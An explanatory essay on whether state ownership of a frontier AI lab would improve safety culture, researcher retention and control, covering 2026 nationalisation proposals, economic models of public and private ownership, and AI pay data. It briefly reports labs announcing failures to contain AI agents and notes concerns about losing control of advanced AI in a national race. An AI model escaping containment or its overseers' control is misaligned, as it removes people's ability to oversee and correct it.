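# Would a state-run AI lab do better than private labs on culture, keeping researchers and ownership?

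## What is a state-run AI lab, and who wants one?

A state-run AI lab is a government-owned organisation that builds artificial intelligence models and whose leaders answer to that government. Several countries have small ones, but none is a frontier lab, meaning one that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. The frontier labs are private: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others, with Chinese companies some months behind. In 2026 the idea that a government should own all or a large part of a frontier lab moved from specialist discussion into American politics.

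Much of the dispute over whether state ownership would improve AI labs concerns three criteria: a lab's internal culture, especially how its staff deal with hazards; its ability to hire and keep researchers; and how its ownership shapes decisions. A lab might do well on one and badly on another. The results might also depend on the kind of state ownership, which takes more forms than "state-run" suggests.

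### Forms of ownership and control

People often confuse four things about a lab: who owns it, who employs the staff, who funds it, and who can overrule the people in charge. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, the US Department of Energy owns the site and Congress funds it, but the scientists are not civil servants. They work for Triad National Security, a consortium of two university systems and a non-profit, which runs the laboratory under contract. The common objection that a government lab must pay government salaries therefore applies to labs whose staff are civil servants, as in a ministry, but not to Los Alamos.

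The table lists the main forms, roughly from most state control to least. Some examples do not build AI, because not every form has a sizeable AI lab.

| Form and example | Owner | Employer of the staff | Who pays | Who can overrule the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency: the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models | The state | The state | Taxpayers | A minister |
| Contractor-operated lab: Los Alamos | The state | The contractor | Taxpayers | The department, through the contract |
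| State-owned company: Humain, a Saudi AI firm | The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | The company | The fund, investors and customers | A board under the crown prince |
| Intergovernmental body: CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | The organisation its member states set up | The organisation | Member states | A council of their delegates |
| Minority public stake: Intel, the chipmaker | Mostly private shareholders | The company | Customers and investors | The board |
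| Regulated private firm: Anthropic | Private shareholders | The company | Customers and investors | The board, and regulators on some matters |

Agencies, contractor-operated labs and state-owned companies are state-run in the strict sense. CERN is a public body too, but no single government can give it orders. Intel and Anthropic are examples of what people call soft nationalisation, in which a government gains more control over private firms through contracts, licences, export rules or minority stakes, without a change of owner.

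The ranking is rough because owning more of a company does not always give a government more power over it. When the US government took about a tenth of Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It owned no part of Anthropic in June 2026, when, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues from this episode that the contest is over who has the authority to decide when a model is safe to release, and that formal seizure is only the most extreme of many possible controls. It also argues that China has little need to seize its AI companies because Beijing can already steer them through procurement, licensing and the allocation of computing power.

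*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) examines what nine governments were building and identifies four approaches. Some governments buy or borrow from private firms, as the United States did with a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power and models, mostly donated by companies. Others fund a network of universities. New York State pays for a computing centre called Empire AI but has little control over it, because scientists at the partner universities make the technical decisions. A third group works through state-owned firms and investment funds, which can recruit people worldwide whom a ministry may not be able to reach. The fourth approach is the public option, a government-built AI service that competes with private ones without replacing them. An agency, a contractor or a state-owned company could run it.

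Private labs also vary, mainly in who can overrule their leaders. Google DeepMind is a division of a listed company, Alphabet, whose management can redirect it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation controls the for-profit business and appoints its board. In all three cases, the firm employs its own staff and sets their pay.

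### Measuring culture, retention and control

Retention is the easiest of the three to measure. It is the share of a given group still employed after a stated period, and a retention figure means little unless it specifies both. If a lab has 200 researchers on 1 January and still employs 150 of them two years later, its two-year retention of researchers is 75 per cent, even if it has hired 300 more people in the meantime. Retention doesn't measure how good the researchers are. A lab can keep everybody because no competitor wants them, so it also helps to know how many of its job offers candidates accept, and where those who decline go.

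Culture is harder to measure. Safety culture means the habits by which staff report hazards and managers act on the reports. Evidence of it comes from confidential staff surveys and complaints, and from records of things that went wrong. Both companies and state bodies now have incident records. LawAI, a legal research organisation, noted in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain AI agents. The count of three companies and one state body doesn't show which kind of organisation has the better safety culture, because it also depends on how many agents each ran, how risky the tests were, whether staff hid accidents, and how willing each organisation was to publish.

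A useful way to compare forms of ownership is to list everyone who could block a particular decision, such as releasing a model or signing a military contract. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's two exclusions, which covered mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who gets to set such limits. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate party with its own board. Inside a government agency, the same refusal would have been an official declining a superior's order. State ownership therefore changes who can say no, and that change can be observed. One may think it better because voters choose the government and nobody elected Anthropic, or worse because it removes a check.

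### The proposals of 2026

The American proposals belong in very different rows of the table. On 31 May the journalist Ezra Klein published a New York Times column calling for a public agenda for AI. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog post with a machine-written summary of the column, lists three of Klein's ideas: a publicly controlled frontier model, subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, and government-guaranteed markets for AI that solves public problems. Klein's model would be a public option, so the government would not take over an existing company and would have to recruit a research staff from scratch.

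In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the existing large AI companies, payable in stock. His justification was that their models draw on the writing, art and code of millions of people whom nobody asked or paid. A bill followed on 18 June. Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, reported that it would apply to AI companies with annual sales above 200 million dollars, and that Sanders valued the resulting fund at 7 trillion dollars. He expected a 5 per cent dividend to pay every American about 1,000 dollars a year, although OpenAI and Anthropic were not then profitable.

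Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. According to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, they would exercise all the shares' voting rights and choose people to sit on each company's board. The senator wants the public to have as many board seats as the other owners so that it can block harmful decisions. Under ordinary majority voting, a holder of exactly half the votes can block any resolution but can't pass one alone. The plan would therefore give the state a veto over the labs but not the power to run them, and the staff would keep working for the same employers.

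The bill had no cosponsors when the senator introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out in November. Munis reported that Trump had also proposed a government stake in AI companies, but had not said how large it would be or what it would be for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senator that the public should have equity but that half was too much. By July OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5 per cent, worth about 42.6 billion dollars, according to AI Actually (2026), a newsletter relaying the Financial Times. A stake of that size would bring in money but would not, on its own, let the government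 block any of the company's decisions.

Data scientist Nathan E. Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier shared Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but thought a government stake in AI companies was a bad way to pursue them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued that a government with trillions of dollars in AI shares would want the shares to rise, and so would relax regulation and suppress competition to help the companies. Their example was Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but has not, in their view, turned those companies green. They preferred to tax the firms and build a public option, which would set a standard that private products had to match to win customers.

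By August, Schneier and Sanders had gone further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially and split each in two. The research and product side would become something like a national lab overseen by Congress, and the data centres would run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. It is unclear whether the lab would be a government agency or run by a contractor. The essay refers to both "US government agencies" and national labs, but contractors operate most American national labs, including Los Alamos. It also calls for pay in line with the civil service, which fits an agency but is a constraint that the contractor model lets a lab avoid. An agency and a contractor-run lab would lead to quite different predictions about who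 would stay.

The condition has not been met, at least for Anthropic. The company went public in November, and the Associated Press reported that it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants to nationalise AI companies without waiting for a failure. His column of 30 October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers took it for a bailout plan, partly because France had paid owners generously for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), published three days later, replied that the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Confiscation would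 go far beyond how the act has been used on AI so far. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters.

Klein's public option would have to recruit people who already have other offers. A lab seized by the government would start with a full research staff but would have to persuade them to stay, even though many had just lost their shares.

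### The case against

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, written by Adam Thierer and published on 8 June 2026, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that markets are a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas, most fail, and their failures reveal things no official knows beforehand. He argues that a government that co-owned the labs would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation. This is a serious argument against taking over every frontier lab at once, but it has much less force against a public option, which adds a competitor and leaves the private labs in place.

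Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, had attacked Klein's proposal a day earlier in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argued that government is too slow and that a public model would be obsolete before it was finished, citing the failed launch of Healthcare.gov and the tax service's ageing software. He also argued that the government would have to bid against the richest companies in history for scarce engineers, that politicians would fight over where the data centres went, and that whoever held the presidency could influence which sources and values the model favoured.

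The first two objections concern whether a state lab could reach the frontier and staff itself, and the others concern who controls it. Nighohossian thinks the same problems would arise under Senator Sanders's bill. That seems right for political interference, since the commissioners would owe their posts to a president. The hiring problem applies less clearly, because a firm that is half publicly owned would still run its own payroll, although a tax paid in stock would presumably reduce the value of the shares that make up part of its researchers' pay. Healthcare.gov is evidence about one agency and its contractors, and weaker evidence about a state-owned company or a laboratory like Los Alamos.

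Some opponents of a state-run lab are worried about safety rather than free markets. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, considered a US national project that races to build advanced AI. They granted that one central project could impose safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models. But compared with private development under light regulation, they rated the danger of losing control of the AI as equally high and the danger of war as higher. They want an international halt. If they are right, whether a lab is racing matters more than who owns it.

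### Why a raw comparison misleads

Schneier and Sanders name Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI labs. Researchers at Swiss universities built a language model, Apertus, on the country's existing public supercomputers, using only appropriately licensed training data. Schneier and Sanders say that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but that it far surpasses them on transparency and compliance with European rules.

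Neither result is much evidence about the effect of ownership. The Swiss team had different aims and far less money, and it recruited in a different country. A private firm with the same budget and instructions might well have built something similar. The UK's AI Security Institute is even harder to compare with OpenAI, because it mainly tests models that others train. Differences that come from who joins an organisation, or from the tasks it has, are selection effects, and they can be large enough to reverse a conclusion.

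State ownership could drive researchers away even if a state lab kept more of them than a private lab. Suppose the state lab keeps 85 per cent of its researchers over two years and the private lab keeps 70. The 15-point gap is the effect of state ownership on the state lab's retention plus the gap that would remain if both labs were privately owned. That second gap could easily be 20 points. Perhaps the state lab's researchers chose it because they have a strong taste for science, meaning that they will accept less pay for the freedom to choose their problems and publish, or perhaps they live where no frontier firm is hiring. If the second gap is 20 points, state ownership is lowering the state lab's retention by 5 points.

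Following a single laboratory through a change of owner removes much of this problem, because the task and the country stay the same. Some of it remains because governments do not choose at random which labs to take over. Under Schneier and Sanders's August plan, the state would acquire only labs that investors had already abandoned, so a later comparison with the surviving private labs would compare failed labs with successful ones.

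## What does economic theory predict about public and private research labs?

Economists have no state-run frontier lab to study, but since the 1990s they have built several models of how ownership changes the incentives of the people inside an organisation. These models use examples from prisons, drug research and schools, so they need some adapting to apply to AI. Their predictions depend on a few facts, such as how much harm a lab does by rushing and how hard its staff are to replace.

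### Who is allowed to cut corners

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that a government can't write a contract covering everything it wants. If it could, it would hardly matter who owned a lab, because the government could set the same terms for its own employees or for a company and get the same result. But part of what a government wants is non-contractible quality, meaning features of the work, such as care over safety, that a contract cannot specify well enough for a court to enforce.

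Their main example is prisons. The American accreditation standards of the time had 463 items. They covered the calories in meals and the hours between them, but on the use of force they required little more than a written policy restricting it to justified cases, and they barely covered what sort of person should work as a guard. A company could therefore save money on guards without breaking its contract. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to staff and prisoners over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though this compares only three prisons, which may have counted injuries differently. A contract with an AI lab would have a similar gap. It could require two weeks of safety testing before a release, but it could hardly specify how hard the testers should try to find problems.

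In the model, one manager runs a facility whose only customer is the government. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into raising quality, which brings a gain of B(i), net of the cost of carrying out the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit. The contract neither forbids the cuts nor requires the improvements, so the facility's owner decides whether to make them.

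A private owner can make the cuts without asking anyone. He keeps all of c(e), and the harm b(e) falls on the government. He has less reason to improve quality, because the government pays nothing extra until it agrees a new price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides then split the gain equally. So he chooses e and i to make this as large as possible:

c(e) + ½B(i) − e − i

A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, and the government takes the harm into account before giving it. Her bargaining position is also weaker, because the government could dismiss her and have a successor carry out some of her ideas. L is the fraction of the gain that would leave with her. It equals 1 if nobody could replace her and 0 if anybody could. She and the government split that fraction, so she maximises:

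(L/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + B(i)] − e − i

The best outcome for society maximizes c(e) − b(e) + B(i) − e − i. By that standard, the private owner cuts costs too much because he ignores b(e), and he improves quality too little. The public manager does too little of both. Hart and colleagues prove that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower.

### The model with numbers

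Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, B(i) = 4√i and L = 0.5, and that cutting costs does a lot of damage, with b(e) = 3√e. The private owner keeps cutting costs until one more unit of effort saves only one unit of cost, which happens at e = 4. This saves 8 but does 6 units of damage and takes 4 units of effort, so society loses 2. He stops improving quality at i = 1, which produces a benefit of 4 for 1 unit of effort, a net gain of 3. The total surplus is therefore 3 − 2 = 1.

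The public manager receives a quarter of any net gain. She hardly cuts costs at all, and her effort on quality reaches only 0.25. The cuts add about 0.11 to the surplus and the quality improvements add 1.75, for a total of about 1.86. Public ownership does better here mainly because it gives her so little reason to make damaging cost cuts.

If the damage is milder, with b(e) = √e, the private owner behaves as before because he ignores the damage. But his cuts now do more good than harm, and private ownership yields 5.0, compared with about 2.73 under public ownership.

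| Harm from cost-cutting | Ownership | Effort on cutting costs (e) | Effort on quality (i) | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, b = 3√e | Private | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Severe, b = 3√e | Public | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| Severe, b = 3√e | Ideal | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Mild, b = √e | Private | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Mild, b = √e | Public | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.73 |
| Mild, b = √e | Ideal | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |

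(In the original model the harm grows at least in proportion to effort. A square root breaks that assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic simple and still leaves one best choice in every row.)

With these functions, public ownership does better than private ownership once the harm from cost-cutting reaches about 63 per cent of the money saved. Neither comes close to the ideal when the harm is severe, which is a reason to look for arrangements that mix the two.

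The result also depends on L. If nobody could replace the public manager, L would be 1, and public ownership would produce about 3.19 in the severe case and 4.69 in the mild one, nearly as much as private ownership. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, so the usual complaint about unmotivated public employees may apply to them less, but only if a state lab can bargain with them. Under a fixed civil-service pay scale, even an irreplaceable scientist can't claim half the value of an idea.

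Economists also disagree about where the weak incentives come from. Hart and colleagues assume that public managers are easier to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes them to softer budget constraints, meaning that a public body can expect more money when it overspends. If that is right, hiring irreplaceable people would not fix the weak incentives.

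### Speed as a way of cutting costs

For an AI lab, e can stand for effort spent on releasing a model sooner by skipping safety work, c(e) for the value of the time saved, b(e) for the added risk, and i for effort spent on inventing better safety methods. The theory then predicts that a private lab would be better than a state-run lab at inventing safety methods, but more likely to skip safety work.

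The first half of that prediction holds only if a customer will pay for safety. In the model, the government pays. In the AI market, customers pay for usefulness and reliability, but few would pay more to reduce the chance of a disaster that mostly affects other people. If nobody pays for safety, the private owner sets i at zero, and his total in the mild case drops from 5.0 to 2.0, below the public lab's 2.73. A government that wanted to keep the labs private could make up much of the difference by buying safety improvements.

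The model fits AI labs imperfectly in other ways too. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from one more cost cut never exceeds the saving, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in reality. It may well fail for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, and that strengthens the case for an owner who counts the harm. Also, e in the model is the effort a manager puts into cutting costs, such as hunting for cheaper suppliers. Skipping a safety test takes no effort, so a tired or lazy public manager might skip it too, and the model doesn't account for that.

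Hart and colleagues also find that private supply gives the ideal result when customers can judge quality for themselves and many firms compete at every level of quality, because a firm that lets quality slip has to accept a lower price. They think this works for schools but much less well for hospitals, where patients often can't tell that a hospital has withheld care to save money. AI seems to resemble schools in that users quickly find out whether a model writes good code, but it resembles hospitals in that users can't see whether the developer contained the model properly during testing.

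Hart and colleagues also apply their theory to two cases in defence, and AI doesn't fit neatly into either. They favour private firms for making weapons, because a government can specify the performance it wants and innovation matters so much. They favour public control of armed forces and nuclear stockpiles, because a private owner could use an emergency to extract a huge payment. A government that suspects a general of treason can fire him at once, but it would have to wait for a private company to break its contract. They think renegotiating with a contractor every time would cost too much for tasks that change unpredictably, such as foreign policy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a renegotiation of this kind, and from the Pentagon's side it illustrates the case for government ownership.

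In this theory, forms of state ownership differ mainly in who may approve changes, and legal title matters less. Hart and colleagues treat a company that buys the right to run a government prison for some years as its private owner for that period. A contractor-operated lab like Los Alamos would therefore count as private to the extent that the contractor makes the daily decisions, and as public to the extent that the department must approve them. Hart and colleagues also note that regulation works like an incomplete contract, so a regulated private lab has a private owner's incentives in whatever the rules don't cover.

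### When to let scientists choose

The manager in this model cares only about money and effort, but many researchers also care about the science itself. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) ask when a lab should let these researchers choose their own work and when it should pay them to follow instructions.

In their model, a project has a fixed number of stages and yields a payoff V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does nothing for the project. The scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α, and having to take the less attractive one is as bad for the scientist as losing z in wages. A scientist who is free to choose will work for R, the wage available in another job, while one who must take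 the practical approach will want R + (1 − α)z, to make up for the chance of preferring the alternative.

At the last stage the two regimes are worth:

- direction: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- freedom: αpV − R

Subtracting one from the other shows that direction is better when pV > z. At earlier stages, V is replaced by Π, the value of reaching the next stage, so direction is better when pΠ > z. Since Π is smaller when the final payoff is further away, a well-run project starts with freedom, ends with direction and never switches back.

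In a three-stage project where V is 40, p and α are both 0.5, z is 6 and R is 0.5, a directed scientist costs 3.5 and a free one 0.5. At the last stage, direction is worth 16.5 and freedom 9.5. One stage earlier, direction is worth about 4.8 and freedom about 3.6. At the first stage, direction would lose 1.1 while freedom would gain 0.7, so a lab that insisted on directing its scientists from the beginning would never start the project.

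In a longer example, Aghion and colleagues let the number of scientists vary. The best plan leaves the first three of eight stages to academics and has a 7.8 per cent chance of success. If a firm takes over after one stage, the chance falls to 4.4 per cent, because the firm pays higher wages and so hires few people for the early work. Academics are also free to leave the planned project for work that may start a new line of research, which a firm would have stopped them from doing.

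Training the next frontier model is late-stage work: the recipe is mostly known, the payoff is near and enormous, and thousands of people have to coordinate their work. Studying how a neural network represents a lie, or seeking a replacement for today's training methods, is at a much earlier stage. The model therefore implies that managers should direct the training run but let researchers choose their own speculative work, whoever owns the lab. It also implies that managers should start directing research at an earlier stage as AI becomes more valuable.

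This is a problem for some of the 2026 proposals. Schneier and Sanders's national lab might attract researchers at civil-service pay by offering them freedom in their research, but only if it actually gives them that freedom. A state lab told to match OpenAI by a certain date would have to direct its researchers' work, and so would have to pay them the full wage. A state lab doing long-range safety research could give researchers that freedom and pay them less.

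The size of the discount depends on what researchers want, which has to be settled by evidence. In the model, freedom makes a project viable one stage earlier than a firm could manage only if αz, the value a researcher places on independence, exceeds R, the value of the researcher's outside option. Aghion and colleagues imagine R as the wage of, for example, a taxi driver. For an AI researcher, R is more likely to be the value of an offer from a rival lab, minus the drawback of having to take orders there. Not many people would value their independence above that.

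A promise of freedom also has to be believable. Some firms let employees spend a day a week on their own ideas, but the owner can take that day back and has more reason to do so as the payoff approaches. Aghion and colleagues suggest that universities can keep the promise because their administrators have little reason to interfere when they don't share in any profits. A minister doesn't share in profits either, but she may interfere to get an announcement before an election. To make its promise believable, a state lab would need something to restrain her, such as tenure for its researchers or a long contract with an independent operator.

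None of this implies that state ownership itself makes a lab better at basic research. Aghion and colleagues set aside whether the universities in their model are public or private, and a government lab working to a minister's deadline would behave like the model's private firm. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applies the same ideas to mouse genetics but uses "public" to mean academic, which makes it easy to confuse academic labs with state-owned ones.

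### Matching people to a mission

Belief in the work, like freedom, can substitute for pay. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study organisations whose workers care whether the project succeeds. Their model, too, leaves out whether the organisation is publicly or privately owned. They point out that a government-owned car plant has much the same incentive problems as Ford.

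In their model, the worker's effort is the probability of success, and the worker sets it equal to the bonus for success plus the personal satisfaction from it. When outside job offers are poor, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. If the worker values success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who shares the mission and values success at 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45 per cent of the time. A lukewarm worker who values success at 0.1 gets a larger bonus, 0.25, but succeeds only 35 per cent of the time.

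When a worker has good outside offers, the employer has to match them, and the outside market alone determines the worker's effort. A shared mission still lowers the bonus, but it no longer makes the worker work harder. Frontier AI researchers seem to be in this position, since several firms bid for them. A state lab with an inspiring purpose should therefore expect to save some money on pay for people who believe in it, but not to get extra effort from them.

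A state lab would also have to keep its purpose steady. Besley and Ghatak observe that voters can in effect replace a public agency's employer, while the staff, who joined for the old mission, stay. In the numbers above, an election that lowered every 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the success rate from 45 to 35 per cent and raise the bonuses. People who like the new mission would gradually replace those who don't, but in a country that changes direction every four or eight years, that process might never finish. An American lab whose task was safety under one president and military advantage under the next would be an extreme example.

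Private labs have a form of the same weakness. Besley and Ghatak discuss "mission drift", in which the people in charge move away from the purpose that attracted the staff, and they suggest a board of trustees as a safeguard. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and OpenAI's controlling foundation could both act as similar safeguards, depending on how they work in practice.

The theory also counts against putting everyone in one national lab. Besley and Ghatak compare schools that must all follow one compromise curriculum with schools that each choose their own and attract teachers who like it. Teachers in every school are more motivated under the second system. By the same reasoning, a researcher who wants open models and one who thinks they are reckless will both work better in separate labs than under a compromise policy. Adding a public lab alongside the private ones would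 give researchers more missions to choose from, while merging the existing labs would give them fewer.

Some economic theory predicts that mission-driven organisations resist change. An innovation that saves money may still fail if staff dislike it, because the loss of motivation can outweigh the saving. In an AI lab, this resistance could be useful as well as harmful, since staff attached to careful testing would make it harder for a new director to drop it.

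### Agencies with too many goals

A mission can only motivate people if they know what it is. Public agencies often have several missions, and politicians have reasons to keep them vague.

Officials seldom get large bonuses, so much of their motivation comes from wanting to impress future employers. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, model this as an effort to influence how the labour market judges a person's ability. The incentive is only as strong as the link between what people do and what outsiders conclude from it. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, the companion paper on government agencies, finds that pursuing multiple missions weakens that link, and that it weakens further when missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which goals the agency is pursuing.

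A national AI lab could easily end up in this position. Congress might tell it to build the best model in the world, keep the public safe, help American companies and spread its data centres fairly among the states. If its model came second, an observer couldn't tell whether the director was incompetent or had given priority to safety. Knowing this, the director would have less reason to work hard on either the model or safety.

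The theory also predicts that governments give less autonomy to agencies with many missions. That would make the trade described by Aghion and colleagues harder to arrange, because a lab that politicians supervise closely can't credibly offer its scientists freedom. But the paper also finds that specialised officials have stronger incentives and that a strong profession can give an agency a sense of mission. Both findings favour a state body with one narrow job, and the UK's AI Security Institute fits this description better than a state-run frontier lab would.

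A private lab also has a fuzzy mission if it promises investors a return and humanity a safe transition. Outsiders can at least judge it by its sales and share price, although neither measures safety.

### Governments that want something else

In the model of Hart and colleagues, public ownership helps with safety because the government considers the harm before approving a shortcut, but a real government may not. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who don't act in the public interest. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private owner with a secure contract can afford a bigger bribe. Politicians who use public jobs to win votes keep too much in public ownership. So the quality of a country's government affects both how well a state lab would work and whether politicians choose the right form of ownership.

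For AI, the more serious worry is that a government may want speed as much as any company does. None of the four models includes a rival the lab must beat. The closest they come is competition for customers, which tends to improve quality. In a race, the reward goes to whoever finishes first, so every competitor has a reason to cut corners.

Adding a contest with a rival to the earlier example shows what might happen. Suppose that in the mild case, moving faster also wins the owner a prize of 2√e, which comes entirely at the rival's expense and adds nothing to the general good. The private owner raises e from 4 to 9, and total surplus falls from 5.0 to 3.0. If the public lab's government wants the prize just as badly, its manager still receives only a quarter of any gain, so she speeds up much less. Because she was too slow to begin with, the surplus rises from 2.73 to about 3.23, which is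 now higher than under the private owner.

That protection would last only as long as the government left the weak incentives alone. A president who believed that a foreign rival was months from a decisive lead could offer large bonuses or order the lab to stop testing, and its director could hardly refuse. Barnett and Scher assume this kind of government when they object to a national race. The safety case for state ownership therefore depends heavily on whether the state is racing, and a lab founded to win a race is the least likely to benefit from weak incentives.

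## Can a state-run lab pay enough to hire and keep frontier researchers?

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a lab that directs its researchers' work has to pay them the full market wage. Training a frontier model requires that kind of direction, so a state-run lab would have to compete with private pay to do it. In 2026 private labs pay far more than most governments allow, and most of the difference comes from shares, which a government agency can't offer.

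### What private labs pay

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, which is $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The average covers everyone from sales staff to senior scientists, and a few very large awards can raise it. It is also based on accounting costs, in which share awards are valued by a formula, so it may differ a lot from what an employee eventually receives.

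Salary appears to be roughly a fifth of what an average Anthropic employee costs. American employers must report the salary when they sponsor a foreign worker for an H-1B visa, and McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* compares AI firms using filings since the start of 2025. Anthropic's average salary was about $264,000. Five of its 2026 filings were above $1 million, including two for technical staff at $1.38 million, while OpenAI's highest was $685,000. The filings leave out shares and cover only visa holders.

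OpenAI's London office had 110 employees in 2025, who received £87 million in wages and £168 million in shares. That averages £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million the year before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Guardian. The average probably understates what a researcher earns, because researchers are the best paid people there and the office also employs sales and government-affairs staff.

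The most famous pay packages are a poor guide to ordinary pay. In July 2025 Meta was said to be offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both confirmed these offers. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. Kabir mentions a Meta recruit whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left in September 2026 after one year. Such packages normally pay out over several years, so someone who leaves early collects only part of the reported sum.

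### What Anthropic's listing did for its staff

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its employees held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At a share price of $83, an option at that average price is worth about $80. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, valued employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

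Most employees hold far less than the $44 million average. Cameron also reports estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is slightly over half the workforce, the median employee has around $10 million. These estimates come from a model, not ownership records, and Fore gives a lower count of at least 400 people above $100 million.

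A new recruit would not get $10 million either. The people who made large gains received options when the shares were worth a few dollars, whereas someone who joins now receives shares at the market price. To hire that person, a state lab has to compete with annual pay of perhaps $1.28 million, which is still difficult.

The listing might even make some experienced researchers easier for a government to hire. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Somebody with several million dollars can afford to take a government salary, but can also afford to retire or start a company. The listing also helps with conflicts of interest. An official who tests AI models shouldn't own part of a company that makes them, and shares are much easier to sell once a company is listed.

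### What governments can pay

Most US federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000. Agencies can pay more for a limited number of critical posts, but normally no more than a cabinet secretary's salary of about $250,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the general cap in total pay, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. That would be roughly $400,000 and at least $1 million, which fits the Anthropic figures fairly well.

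Many private employers can't match the labs' pay either. In the visa filings, JPMorgan's machine-learning and AI staff earned an average of $175,000, which is below the federal ceiling. A New York recruiter told McMurray that other banks face similar limits. A government that wants good AI engineers for ordinary work may therefore be competing with banks, whose pay it has some chance of matching.

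The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it has some freedom to pay technical staff more. Its 2025 job advertisements offered most of them between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil-service salary and a technical allowance. At the lower end, the allowance was about as large as the salary. This is generous for the civil service, but OpenAI's average London employee received more than five times the institute's maximum in wages alone, and sixteen times that maximum with shares included. Both organisations recruit in London, so differences in living costs can't explain the gap.

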